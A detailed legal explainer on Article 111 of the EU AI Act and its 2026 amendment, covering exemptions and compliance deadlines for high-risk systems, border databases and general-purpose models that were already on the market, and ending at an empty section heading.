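# Article 111 of the EU AI Act: the rules for AI systems and models already on the market

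## What Article 111 says

Article 111 of the EU AI Act determines how far the Act applies to AI that was already on the market or in use when its rules began to apply. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and imposes lighter duties on generative tools and the large models they are built on. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and most other provisions since 2 August 2026. The requirements for sensitive uses apply only from December 2027, a date set by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, also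 replaced one paragraph of Article 111 and added another, but many web pages still carry the 2024 wording.

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and at each stage some systems are already on the market. For example, a program that ranks job applicants may have been on sale to employers since 2025. From 2 December 2027, the Act requires the maker of such a program to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before the first sale. This program was first sold two years earlier. Without a written rule, the courts would have had to guess whether the legislators meant the maker to do the assessment late, to have a few more years, or to be left alone. Article 111 gives most of the groups it covers extra time. Operators of high-risk systems outside the public sector get an exemption that may never end, which saves them the cost of reworking old products but leaves the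 people affected without the Act's protection.

### The terms the rules depend on

Article 111 dates a system by one of two events. *Placing on the market* is the first time anyone makes an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market. *Putting into service* is the supply of a system for first use in the EU, either directly to its user or for the supplier's own use. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring program places it on the market, while a bank that builds one for its own loan desk puts it into service. Under paragraphs 1 and 2, either event counts. Paragraphs 3 and 4 mention only placing on the market, so on a literal reading a company that built an image generator only for its own use gets no extra time under paragraph 4.

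The *provider* is whoever develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The *deployer* is the person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. *Operator* covers both, as well as importers, distributors, authorised representatives and certain product manufacturers. Paragraph 2 exempts operators, so both the firm that sold an old hiring program and the employer that still uses it are exempt.

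A system can be *high-risk* in two ways. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's client alert, highlights recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement, education and border control among these uses. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or is such a product itself, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed the product route. A component that only assists the user, improves performance or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The high-risk requirements do not apply to a component excluded in this way, so its provider does not need paragraph 2.

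The amendment also moved machinery out of the main group and into Section B of Annex I, where the Act's requirements reach products only through their own sector's law. It requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Since paragraph 2 limits the application of "this Regulation", meaning the AI Act, the machinery rules will presumably have to determine what happens to machines already sold.

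A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The Act regulates models and systems separately, so Article 111 has one paragraph for general-purpose models and another for the generative systems built on them.

Under recital 39 of the amendment, a provider that lawfully placed one unit of a given "type and model" on the market before the cut-off date may keep selling further units of that type and model afterwards without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption therefore covers future sales of an old design as well as the units customers already have. A recital guides the reading of a law but is not itself binding, and the operative text of paragraph 2 does not mention types, models or units.

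### The four paragraphs

In each row, the system or model must have been on the market or, under paragraphs 1 and 2, in service before the cut-off date.

| Paragraph | Who falls under it | Cut-off date | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI components of the EU's Annex X databases | 2 August 2027 | Postponement to 31 December 2030 |
| 2, first sentence | Operators of all other high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Exemption without an end date, lost on a significant change in design |
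| 2, second sentence | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities | As in the row above | Postponement to 2 August 2030 |
| 3 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Postponement to 2 August 2027 |
| 4 | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Postponement to 2 December 2026, for the marking duty only |

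Paragraph 1 concerns the large IT systems that EU countries share for borders, visas, asylum and criminal records. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X* lists the laws that set them up, beginning with the three regulations on the Schengen Information System. The paragraph requires the systems' AI components to comply by the end of 2030 but, oddly, names no provider, deployer or authority as responsible. Periodic evaluations of each system must also take the Act's requirements into account, as must any replacement or amendment of the laws behind it.

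Paragraph 2 covers every other high-risk system. For existing systems, the Act applies to operators only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from the cut-off date on. Until then, these operators are exempt from the whole Regulation except Article 5, although the drafters could have exempted them from the high-risk requirements alone. The exemption has no general end date, so a provider that never makes a significant change to a system stays exempt for that system indefinitely. What counts as significant is the hardest question the article raises. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the paragraph's second sentence sets a final compliance date.

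Unlike the paragraphs before it, paragraph 3 has a cut-off date that has already passed. General-purpose models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, when the duties for such models began to apply, must comply by 2 August 2027. Paragraph 4 postpones only one duty, the Article 50(2) requirement to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. That four-month postponement ended on 2 December 2026 and is the only one that has ended so far.

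### How paragraph 2 takes its date from Article 113

The 2024 version of Article 111(2) set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The amended paragraph instead refers to "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". Chapter III covers high-risk systems, and Article 113 is the Act's timetable. Under Article 113, third paragraph, point (c), the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, so these are the new cut-off dates.

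Providers of Annex III systems now have sixteen more months to release a product that the exemption will cover, and providers of Annex I systems have two more years.

The cross-reference also fixed a mismatch between dates. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the exemption cutoff for all high-risk systems, although the rules for Annex I products were not due to start until 2 August 2027. The maker of a diagnostic program first sold in January 2027 could have sold it without meeting the requirements, but would have had to meet them seven months later. Now the exemption for each class of system closes on the day that class's rules begin.

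The new wording refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but the chapter has no single date of application. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a web copy of the consolidated law, shows that Section 4, on the bodies that certify products, has applied since 2 August 2025, while any part that Article 113 does not list separately follows the general date of 2 August 2026. Read literally, the phrase could mean any of four dates. Recital 39 points to the sensible reading. It refers to systems on the market before the "relevant provisions" apply, which for a high-risk system are Sections 1 to 3. But Article 113 has no rule for choosing the date when a system is high-risk under both annexes.

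Article 111 is also unclear about database components first used between the paragraph 1 cut-off of 2 August 2027 and the start of the main high-risk rules. When the legislators set the cut-off, it fell a year after those rules were due to start, but it now falls four months before them. Suppose an authority first uses a high-risk component of a border database in October 2027, too late for paragraph 1. Paragraph 2 can be read in two ways, and neither result looks deliberate. If it covers the component, the authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply, almost five months before the deadline for older components. But paragraph 2 excludes "the systems referred to in paragraph 1". If that phrase means all database components regardless of age, the authority gets no extra time and must comply from 2 December 2027.

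### Why the prohibitions bind old systems too

Paragraphs 1 and 2 both open with the words "Without prejudice to the application of Article 5", which means that they do not affect Article 5. Article 5 bans practices that the EU considers too harmful, and the ban also covers systems that were already on the market.

The prohibitions in Article 5 can apply to systems already on the market because they cover using a system, as well as placing it on the market and putting it into service. A conformity assessment, by contrast, takes place before a sale. The 2026 amendment added two prohibitions, on AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. Anyone who deploys an image generator to produce such material now breaks the law, even if the generator reached the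 market in 2023. Providers may not place on the market or put into service systems that are intended to produce this material, or that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards.

Paragraphs 3 and 4 do not include the opening words about Article 5 and do not need them. Article 5 concerns AI systems, while paragraph 3 concerns models. Paragraph 4 postpones only the marking duty, so it does not affect Article 5.

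### From Article 83 to the 2026 text

Article 111 began as Article 83 of the Commission's 2021 proposal, which EUR-Lex prints beside the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The Commission's version was more lenient. Under it, the Act "shall not apply" to AI components of the large databases if they were in place by twelve months after the Act's start, unless a change in the underlying laws led to a significant change in a component's design or intended purpose. These are some of the most sensitive systems the EU runs, and the exemption had no end date. Other high-risk systems were exempt on similar terms, until a significant change in "their design or intended purpose". The article set no deadline for public authorities and had no paragraph on general-purpose models.

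Parliament wanted much stricter rules. Its amendments would have given operators of the databases four years from the Act's entry into force to comply, and providers and deployers of systems for public authorities two years. Everyone else would have lost the exemption only if their systems underwent "substantial modifications", a term the Act defines in Article 3(23).

The 2024 Act was a compromise between the two sides. It ended the databases' permanent exemption, as Parliament had asked, but gave them until the end of 2030 to comply. It also set a deadline for public authorities, but one six years after entry into force. The legislators returned to the Commission's test for when a system loses its exemption, "significant changes", but dropped the words "or intended purpose", so that only changes in design count. Paragraph 3, on general-purpose models, was new.

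Delays prompted the next revision. By late 2025, the technical standards that providers need to meet the high-risk requirements were behind schedule, and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision, to be issued once standards and other support were ready. The rules would apply six months after the decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. If no decision came in time, they would apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

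The European Commission's proposal replaced the fixed cut-off date in paragraph 2 with a reference to Article 113 because the start date was not yet known. It also introduced paragraph 4, with a marking deadline of 2 February 2027.

By February 2026 a compromise draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), had removed the moving date by striking out the Commission's decision and making the two fallback dates the only dates. The cross-reference stayed, although the original reason for it was gone. That draft still allowed six months for marking, which the final law cut to four.

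Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June, as Shumaker reports. The amendment is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

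Six days later, on 2 August, the old cut-off would have passed and the requirements for Annex III systems would have begun to apply. The European Parliament and Council therefore had the amendment take effect on the third day after publication "as a matter of urgency".

The amendment left most of Article 111 unchanged. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new versions of paragraph 2 side by side, and they differ only in the cut-off date and minor wording. Both include the phrase "significant changes in their designs". Paragraphs 1 and 3 are unchanged, as is the article's title, which still ends with the misprint "Already Placed on the Marked". Both 2030 deadlines also stayed the same, but the high-risk rules now start later. Under the 2024 text, providers and deployers of older public-sector systems would have had four years between the start of the main high-risk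 rules and their own deadline. They now have two years and eight months for Annex III systems, and two years for Annex I systems.

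## Whether systems already in use should be exempt, and the public sector's 2030 deadlines

In 2026 the legislators moved the exemption's cut-off date but did not settle an older dispute over whether existing high-risk systems should be exempt at all. Industry associations wanted a wider exemption. The EU's data protection authorities objected to the exemption in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, and again in 2026.

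### Why the legislators spared old systems

The Act's preamble gives the reasons for the exemption in one sentence, which DATUREX's *Recital 177* reproduces. The exemption is meant to provide legal certainty, give operators time to adapt, and let systems stay in use, so that the new rules do not disrupt the market. Without it, a bank that lawfully bought a credit-scoring program in 2024 would have to stop using it in December 2027 if its maker could not meet the high-risk requirements that apply from then.

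The EU's late preparations gave operators another argument. In recital 40 of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council wrote that delays to standards, guidance and national authorities risked a significant rise in costs. Technical standards turn the Act's general requirements into concrete steps, and the law presumes that a provider that follows them complies. *AI omnibus* (2026), by DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association for technology companies, describes the delays. In February 2026 the association expected only a limited number of standards by the middle of the year and several not until late 2026 or 2027. Companies would then need at least twelve months to build them into their products. Member States had to designate their enforcement authorities by August 2025, but few had finished.

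This is a good argument for starting the rules later, which is its purpose in recital 40. It does not justify an exemption without an end date, because providers could use a standard published in 2027 to comply by 2032. A better reason for a permanent exemption is that several requirements concern how the provider built the system. The provider must document the design and show that the training data were suitable, and a firm that trained its system in 2021 may no longer have the records. However, providers of public-sector systems must produce the same evidence by 2030, which weakens this reason too.

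Industry associations asked for more than they got. DIGITALEUROPE called paragraph 2 "a crucial safeguard for legal certainty and continuity" and wanted the recital on further units of an old design moved into the article, but the legislators left it as a recital. Eight months earlier, DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) had also asked for the exemption to cover the Act's transparency duties and general-purpose models. It warned that companies might otherwise withdraw older models, because compliance could cost more than the models were worth to them.

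Makers of medical devices are particularly worried because their products already need approval under EU device laws. MedTech Europe (2025), the sector's European association, warned of overlapping requirements and regulatory bottlenecks. According to DIGITALEUROPE, only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to seek designation under the AI Act. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), from the German medical technology association, predicted that many established and safe devices could disappear from the EU market. It asked for at least 24 more months, and the amendment gave device makers 12. BVMed's prediction seems too strong for devices already on sale, since paragraph 2 exempts them until their design changes significantly, but it is more plausible for devices that makers often redesign.

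### The data protection authorities' objections

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a heading of their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) on the Commission's original proposal, they stated that the law "must also cover AI systems already in use".

The two bodies accepted a transition but wanted every existing system to meet all the requirements after an implementation phase. They also found the phrase "significant changes" unclear and proposed a lower threshold, under which any change that may affect compliance would end the exemption. The proposal already used this threshold to decide when a conformity assessment had to be repeated.

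The EDPB and EDPS objected that the test covers only changes to the system. A system can become more dangerous while its design stays the same, for example when attackers find a new way to fool it. They wanted the article to take account of new cyber-attacks and substantiated consumer complaints. For the large databases, they saw no reason to allow more than the 24 months that everyone would have before the Act applied.

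The legislators adopted the idea of a final deadline, but only for public authorities and the databases. They did not add external risks to the test for losing the exemption, so an old system keeps its exemption even if it has become easy to attack.

The EDPB and EDPS returned to the subject when the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Their *Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) pointed out that a later start also means a later cut-off, so more systems count as already on the market. The delay postpones protection by sixteen months for most Annex III systems, but it can permanently remove protection for a system first sold during those months.

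They nevertheless conceded that some reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective". They recalled their 2021 objection but did not ask the legislators to delete the exemption. They suggested keeping the original date for certain duties, such as those on transparency, and called on the Commission and others to keep the delay as short as possible. But the legislators postponed the main high-risk duties together.

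### What people affected by an exempt system lose

Suppose two private employers each reject job applicants in 2028 with the help of a different ranking program. One program reached the market in January 2028. The other has been on sale since 2025, and its design has not changed.

Article 26 requires the employer with the new program to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, to put a competent person in charge of overseeing it, and to keep its logs for at least six months. If the decision significantly affects an applicant, Article 86 entitles them to a clear explanation of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer with the old program has none of these duties under the Act. The old program's maker is also exempt from the Act's requirements for makers of high-risk systems, such as checking the training data for bias.

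The loss under Article 27 is narrower. That article requires some deployers, mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. An ordinary private employer never has to do this assessment, even for a new system, but a bank with an old credit-scoring system would have to if the system were not exempt.

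People still have some protection from exempt systems. Article 5 bans certain practices, including most emotion recognition at work, however old the system is. Under Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. An employer or bank therefore still needs a legal basis for processing personal data in an old system, and must assess the processing beforehand if it is likely to put people at high risk. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor wrote in 2021 that classifying a system as high-risk under the AI Act because of its impact on fundamental rights creates a presumption of high risk under the GDPR too.

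How much protection people lose through the exemption depends partly on how much the GDPR already provides. DIGITALEUROPE argued that the impact assessments required by the GDPR and by Article 27 overlap so much that the GDPR's should replace Article 27's. If they do, people lose less than it seems. But the association also acknowledged that the GDPR assessment focuses on the processing of personal data, while the AI Act's focuses on the system as a whole.

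The GDPR and the AI Act also give different rights to an explanation. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, although the EU's Court of Justice read that phrase broadly in a 2023 case on credit scores. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after reading a program's ranking, the applicant therefore has a clearer claim under Article 86, but the exemption removes that claim.

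### Early releases and frozen designs

An exemption that depends on a date and on an unchanged design could encourage providers to hurry products onto the market before the cut-off date and then avoid improving them.

Providers gain a lot by releasing a system early, because the exemption also covers later sales of an old design. A provider that first sells an Annex III system just before 2 December 2027 avoids requirements that apply to a competitor that starts selling a month later. However, the early provider must settle on a design by the cut-off date, and many buyers will want newer versions.

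The incentive should therefore be strongest for products that change slowly. DIGITALEUROPE gave vehicles, machinery and medical devices as examples of products with long development and certification cycles. Vehicles and machinery are now in the part of Annex I where the Act's main requirements do not apply directly, so medical devices are the most likely case. Suppliers to public authorities gain least from an early release, because their exemption ends in 2030.

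Providers have an incentive to freeze a design because a significant change after the cut-off date obliges them to meet every high-risk requirement, whether the change adds a feature or removes a fault. Suppose a provider discovers in 2029 that its ranking program underrates women and that only a redesign would fix this. Under the AI Act, the provider is better off leaving the program as it is, although the employers who use it have a reason to demand the redesign because discrimination law still applies to them.

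The amendment may add to this difficulty. Its new Article 4a lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. Under paragraph 2, only Article 5 of the Regulation applies to exempt operators, so it is unclear whether they can rely on that permission.

Small repairs are less of a problem if they do not count as significant changes. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the legislators to clarify the related concept of substantial modification so that it would exclude limited changes and updates. Competition also discourages providers from leaving their systems unchanged. In its 2025 paper, DIGITALEUROPE expected many general-purpose models to come under the rules anyway through major updates, and the same should hold for high-risk software built on such models. A provider whose program still ran on a 2027 language model in 2031 would have trouble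 selling it. Old designs are more likely to survive where the buyer is satisfied and the people the system assesses have no say in the purchase, as in hiring and credit.

Both predictions are based on the structure of the rule, and the main documents in the debate offer little evidence to test them. The recitals of the 2026 amendment do not estimate how many existing systems qualify, and the EDPB and EDPS wrote only of "an increased number". Their opinion quotes a Commission figure of at most 1,485 companies, but those are the companies that would have benefited from ending the duty to register systems that providers consider not to be high-risk. The Act's public database of high-risk systems will not show how many existing systems qualify either, because exempt providers do not have to register.

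### Why public authorities must comply by August 2030

For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Recital 177, in DATUREX's copy, gives "public accountability" as the reason and describes the treatment as exceptional. It does not explain further, but a plausible reason is that people applying for social benefits or asylum cannot choose another authority, whereas a customer who distrusts one bank's credit scoring can try another bank.

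A significant change to a system's design brings it under the Act before the 2030 deadline. If a provider makes such a change to a city's benefits program in 2029, the Act applies from then on.

Both the provider and the authority must act, and the authority cannot do the provider's part. It can train staff to oversee a program and tell people that the program is in use, but it cannot write the technical documentation for software the provider designed. If the provider has closed down or refuses to do the work, the authority will probably have to replace the program, and public procurement takes time.

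The wording is less clear for products sold to both public and private customers. If a provider sells the same recruitment program to companies and city councils, the program is only partly "intended to be used by public authorities". The 2030 deadline could then be read as covering every copy or only the copies that authorities use. The difference may matter little in practice, since a provider that has adapted the program for its public customers has little reason to keep selling the old version to private ones.

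The later start of the high-risk rules cut the extra time that older public-sector systems have over new ones from four years to two years and eight months (Annex III) or two years (Annex I). Authorities have not lost any time to comply, because the deadline did not move. A council that bought a benefits program in 2025 had until August 2030 under the 2024 text and still does. If a council first uses a new program in March 2027, it and its supplier now have more than three years to comply. Under the 2024 text, the program would have been too late for the exemption and would have had to comply from the first day.

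Providers should still be able to meet the 2030 deadline even if standards are late. If the last standards appear at the end of 2027 and companies need the twelve months that DIGITALEUROPE estimated, providers will then have about a year and a half left to adapt their older public-sector systems.

### The EU's border, visa and criminal records databases

Paragraph 1 sets a separate deadline for AI components of the EU's large shared databases. The copy of Annex X on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the laws governing six systems and two regulations on connecting them.

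| System | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Schengen Information System | Alerts for border checks, police cooperation and the return of people staying illegally |
| Visa Information System | Visa applications |
| Eurodac | Comparing biometric data in asylum cases and identifying people staying illegally |
| Entry/Exit System | Recording when non-EU nationals enter, leave or are refused entry |
| European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) | Travel permits for visitors who do not need a visa |
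| European Criminal Records Information System for non-EU nationals | Finding out which countries hold information on a person's convictions |

The annex lists laws and does not specify which parts of these databases are AI. Eurodac's biometric comparison may qualify, and so may the ETIAS screening rules. Article 33 of the ETIAS regulation provides for an algorithm that enables profiling by comparing each application with indicators of security, illegal immigration and epidemic risks. Whether this algorithm counts as AI depends on how officials build it, because the AI Act covers systems that infer their outputs, and its recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

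Components in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. The reason recital 177 gives, public accountability, explains why they must comply at all, but not why they get five months longer than other public-sector systems. One possible reason is that the databases exchange data, so a change to one may require changes to others.

The argument against the long wait is that errors in these systems can seriously harm people who have few ways to contest them. A false match may lead a border guard to refuse entry or a caseworker to doubt an asylum claim. Most of those affected are not EU citizens and cannot vote on how the EU runs the systems. The EDPB and EDPS wanted the requirements to apply to the databases from the Act's general date of application. The EDPS will also do some of the supervision, because it is the authority responsible for AI systems that EU institutions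 and agencies use.

The deadline is less clear for components that enter service shortly after the cut-off. A high-risk component first used in October 2027 must comply by 2 August 2030 if paragraph 2 excludes only the older database components, but from 2 December 2027 if it excludes all of them.

Grammatically, the phrase "placed on the market or put into service before 2 August 2027" in paragraph 1 could also describe the databases instead of their AI components. Any component added to a database already running by that date would then have until the end of 2030 to comply.

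This reading is the weakest, because the Act normally uses "placed on the market" and "put into service" for AI systems, and because it would give extra time even to a component added in 2029. The August 2030 date fits the text best, because paragraph 1 identifies its components partly by their age. Nothing in recital 177 suggests that the legislators wanted a new database component to have less time than an ordinary police system of the same age. But the reading that leads to December 2027 is plausible enough that a cautious authority would make the component comply by then.

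## When a changed high-risk system loses its exemption

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system outside the public sector is exempt if it was on the market or in service before its cut-off date. It loses the exemption if its design changes significantly on or after that date.

Under the paragraph, only changes made "as from that date", 2 December 2027, can end the exemption. A provider could completely rebuild a hiring program in November 2027 and keep the exemption if the rebuilt version went on sale before 2 December. The same rebuild in January 2028 would probably end the exemption.

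Under Recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, the first unit must have reached the market "lawfully", a condition that paragraph 2 does not contain. A diagnostic device that its maker sold without the certificate that device law requires would presumably not qualify.

It can also be unclear whether an early release counts as placing on the market. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, finds the line unclear for "private previews", in which developers let selected business customers test a version before its commercial release. Developers usually want a preview to count as testing, so that the Act's duties don't yet apply. But a provider whose only release before December 2027 was a preview would want it to count as placing on the market, so that the system could qualify for the exemption. Supervised real-world tests under Article 60 do not help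 such a provider, because the Act does not treat them as placing on the market.

### Which copies count as the old system

Under recital 39, the date that counts is when the first unit of a system's "type and model" reached the market. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, each individual product has its own date. As Sorena explains in a guide for manufacturers, later units of an existing model must therefore meet any new rules that apply when those units reach the market. For example, a scanner with built-in diagnostic AI that leaves the factory in September 2028, two years after the maker sold the first identical one, is exempt under recital 39 but would have to comply with the AI Act under the Blue Guide's approach.

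For software that customers download, the answer depends on what counts as a "unit". Developers debated this in 2025 when discussing the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products. *Placing software on the market* (Zimmermann, 2025) quotes a message from Tobie Langel arguing that each download is a separate product. Langel pointed out that manufacturers must keep their documentation for ten years after placing a product on the market. If that period ran from the first download, a firm that sold the same program for twelve years could discard the documents while still selling it.

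The European Commission disagreed in March 2026, when its *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), then a draft, treated a software maker as placing "a virtually infinite number of copies" on the market with its first offer. A copy bought two weeks later has the same date as the first, as does version 1.0.1 unless the update is a substantial modification. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the final guidance keeps the rule for later downloads but treats variants with different components or functions as distinct products. If the same approach applied to AI, selling the basic edition of a hiring program before the cutoff date might not exempt a premium edition launched in 2028.

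This guidance does not apply to other EU laws, but the choice of approach makes little difference for unchanged software. If all copies reach the market together, a download in 2029 is exempt even without recital 39. If each download is a separate product, recital 39 exempts it as a further unit of the same type and model. When a provider runs the program on its own servers, new customers gain access to a system that is already in use.

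The recital therefore matters most for hardware, where it departs from the Blue Guide. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions, so recital 39 can settle the point only if the wording of paragraph 2 allows its interpretation. It probably does, because the paragraph refers to changes in systems' "designs", and many units can share one design. The legislators also wrote the recital specifically for this paragraph, whereas the Blue Guide covers product law in general. A court would probably follow the recital, but a maker that plans to sell one device for ten years is still relying on a non-binding text.

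The recital also does not address units whose design has changed only slightly. Later units keep the exemption while the design "remains unchanged", but only a "significant change" obliges the provider to comply. Since paragraph 2 itself requires a significant change, the better view is that a slightly changed unit stays exempt.

### Why each class has its own cut-off date

A hiring program first sold in March 2027 is exempt only if "the date of application of Chapter III" means December 2027. The phrase could also mean August 2025 or August 2026, because parts of the chapter began to apply earlier.

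The amendment's recitals make both readings unlikely. In recital 40, the European Parliament and Council explained that the gap between the dates for the two classes follows the original timetable. The aim, according to recital 39, is to give providers "sufficient time". A cut-off in August 2025 would remove the exemption from systems that the 2024 text covered, and a cut-off in August 2026 would keep the old date despite the new wording.

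Some texts that predate the amended article still use August 2026 as the cut-off. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act refers to the "general date of application", and the amendment did not update it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, also give 2 August 2026, although their preceding paragraph lists the postponed dates. Neither text can override the amended article.

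The dates conflict for a system that belongs to both classes, such as software that ranks emergency patients and is also a medical device. If it first goes on sale in spring 2028, it is too late for the exemption under the Annex III date but in time under the other. The provider should assume that the system is not exempt, because the rules for Annex III systems will already apply to it.

### What counts as a significant change

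The Act does not define "significant changes in their designs", but Recital 177 describes the concept as "equivalent in substance" to substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines. A substantial modification is a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

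Recital 177 covers significant changes in a system's "design or intended purpose", while paragraph 2 mentions only designs. For example, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants might rewrite the program's manual and brochures in 2028 to offer it for promotion decisions as well, without changing the software. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in such materials, so the purpose has changed but the design has not. The program loses its exemption under the recital but keeps it on a literal reading of paragraph 2.

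The wording better supports the vendor's argument. The legislators removed "or intended purpose" from the Commission's original article, and recital 39 also mentions only the design. But the legislators adopted recital 177 together with the article, and the literal reading would let providers move an unassessed program into a new sensitive use. Only a court can settle the point. Until one does, the safer course for a vendor is to treat a new purpose as ending the exemption.

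If a firm turns a general office assistant into a recruitment tool in 2028, the system first becomes high-risk through its new purpose, and the firm can hardly claim an exemption for high-risk systems that were already on the market. But under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A provider that failed to exclude recruitment in 2026 could then argue that its assistant was already a high-risk system at that time.

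### Judging a change without an earlier assessment

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification is judged against the system's initial conformity assessment. Most existing Annex III systems will never have had one, because the duty to carry it out starts on the cut-off date. Schnurr describes a similar difficulty with general-purpose AI systems, which also lack an initial assessment to compare against.

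Taken literally, the definition leads to extreme results when no assessment exists. One could argue that the provider foresaw nothing, so any later change that affects compliance is substantial. One could also argue that no modification can be substantial without an assessment, so the exemption never ends. The second reading would make the words "only if" in paragraph 2 pointless.

The phrase "equivalent in substance" allows a more sensible approach, in which an authority could compare the system before and after the change and check whether the change affects anything the high-risk requirements protect, such as accuracy, robustness or human oversight. The provider's test results and design documents from before the cut-off would replace the missing assessment, so providers would benefit from keeping dated records of what their systems did in late 2027. This approach is an inference from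 the recital, and the Act does not set out this procedure.

It is also unclear whether an improvement can end the exemption. Under the Blue Guide, as Schnurr summarizes it, a modified product becomes a new one only if the change introduces a different hazard or raises the level of risk. Article 3(23) requires only that compliance "is affected", which Schnurr reads as covering changes for better or worse. On that reading, a hiring program could lose its exemption because of a redesign that makes it fairer. Under the Blue Guide's test, it would keep the exemption unless the redesign created some other risk. That test would therefore weaken the incentive to leave faulty designs alone.

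Paragraph 2 gives a provider no extra time to comply fully once its system loses the exemption. The Blue Guide lets makers of modified products reuse tests for unaffected parts, but the provider of an exempt system may have no earlier tests to reuse. The Cyber Resilience Act is less strict. Orrick reports that a substantial modification to a product from before that law's start does not oblige the maker to bring the whole product into compliance.

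### Systems that keep learning and changes by customers

Some systems continue to learn from new data after their release. Under Article 43(4), the resulting changes are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. An existing system that never had an assessment cannot meet that condition as written. Its provider can argue more simply that if the design always included learning from new data, such learning does not change the design. This argument is weaker if the system learns to do something its original limits excluded, or if the provider retrains it by hand on a new kind of data.

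A change to one system can also affect others that nobody has altered. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. An update to the scoring program can make the alarms less reliable even though the alarm program hasn't changed. Since the exemption in paragraph 2 depends on a system's own design, the alarm program would keep it.

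Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If an employer adds video analysis to an old hiring program in 2028, the employer will probably have to carry out the conformity assessment. The vendor's other customers should remain exempt, because the employer changed its own copy, not the design the vendor sells. Paragraph 2 does not address this case, so the conclusion rests on the type-and-model approach of recital 39.

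The vendor may still have to help the employer comply. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give the new one the necessary information, technical access and other help, and the 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty probably covers a vendor that was exempt until the change, because Article 111(2) applies the Act to "operators" of a significantly changed system, whoever changed it. But that vendor may never have written the documentation the employer needs.

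Adjusting settings is less likely to count as a change in design. Schnurr describes an HR department that uses the vendor's own interface to alter the scoring weights and lower the shortlist threshold. These adjustments can change who gets an interview, and he leaves open whether they amount to a substantial modification. For an existing system, the employer can argue that the system it bought was designed to have adjustable weights.

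### Guidance from medical devices and cybersecurity

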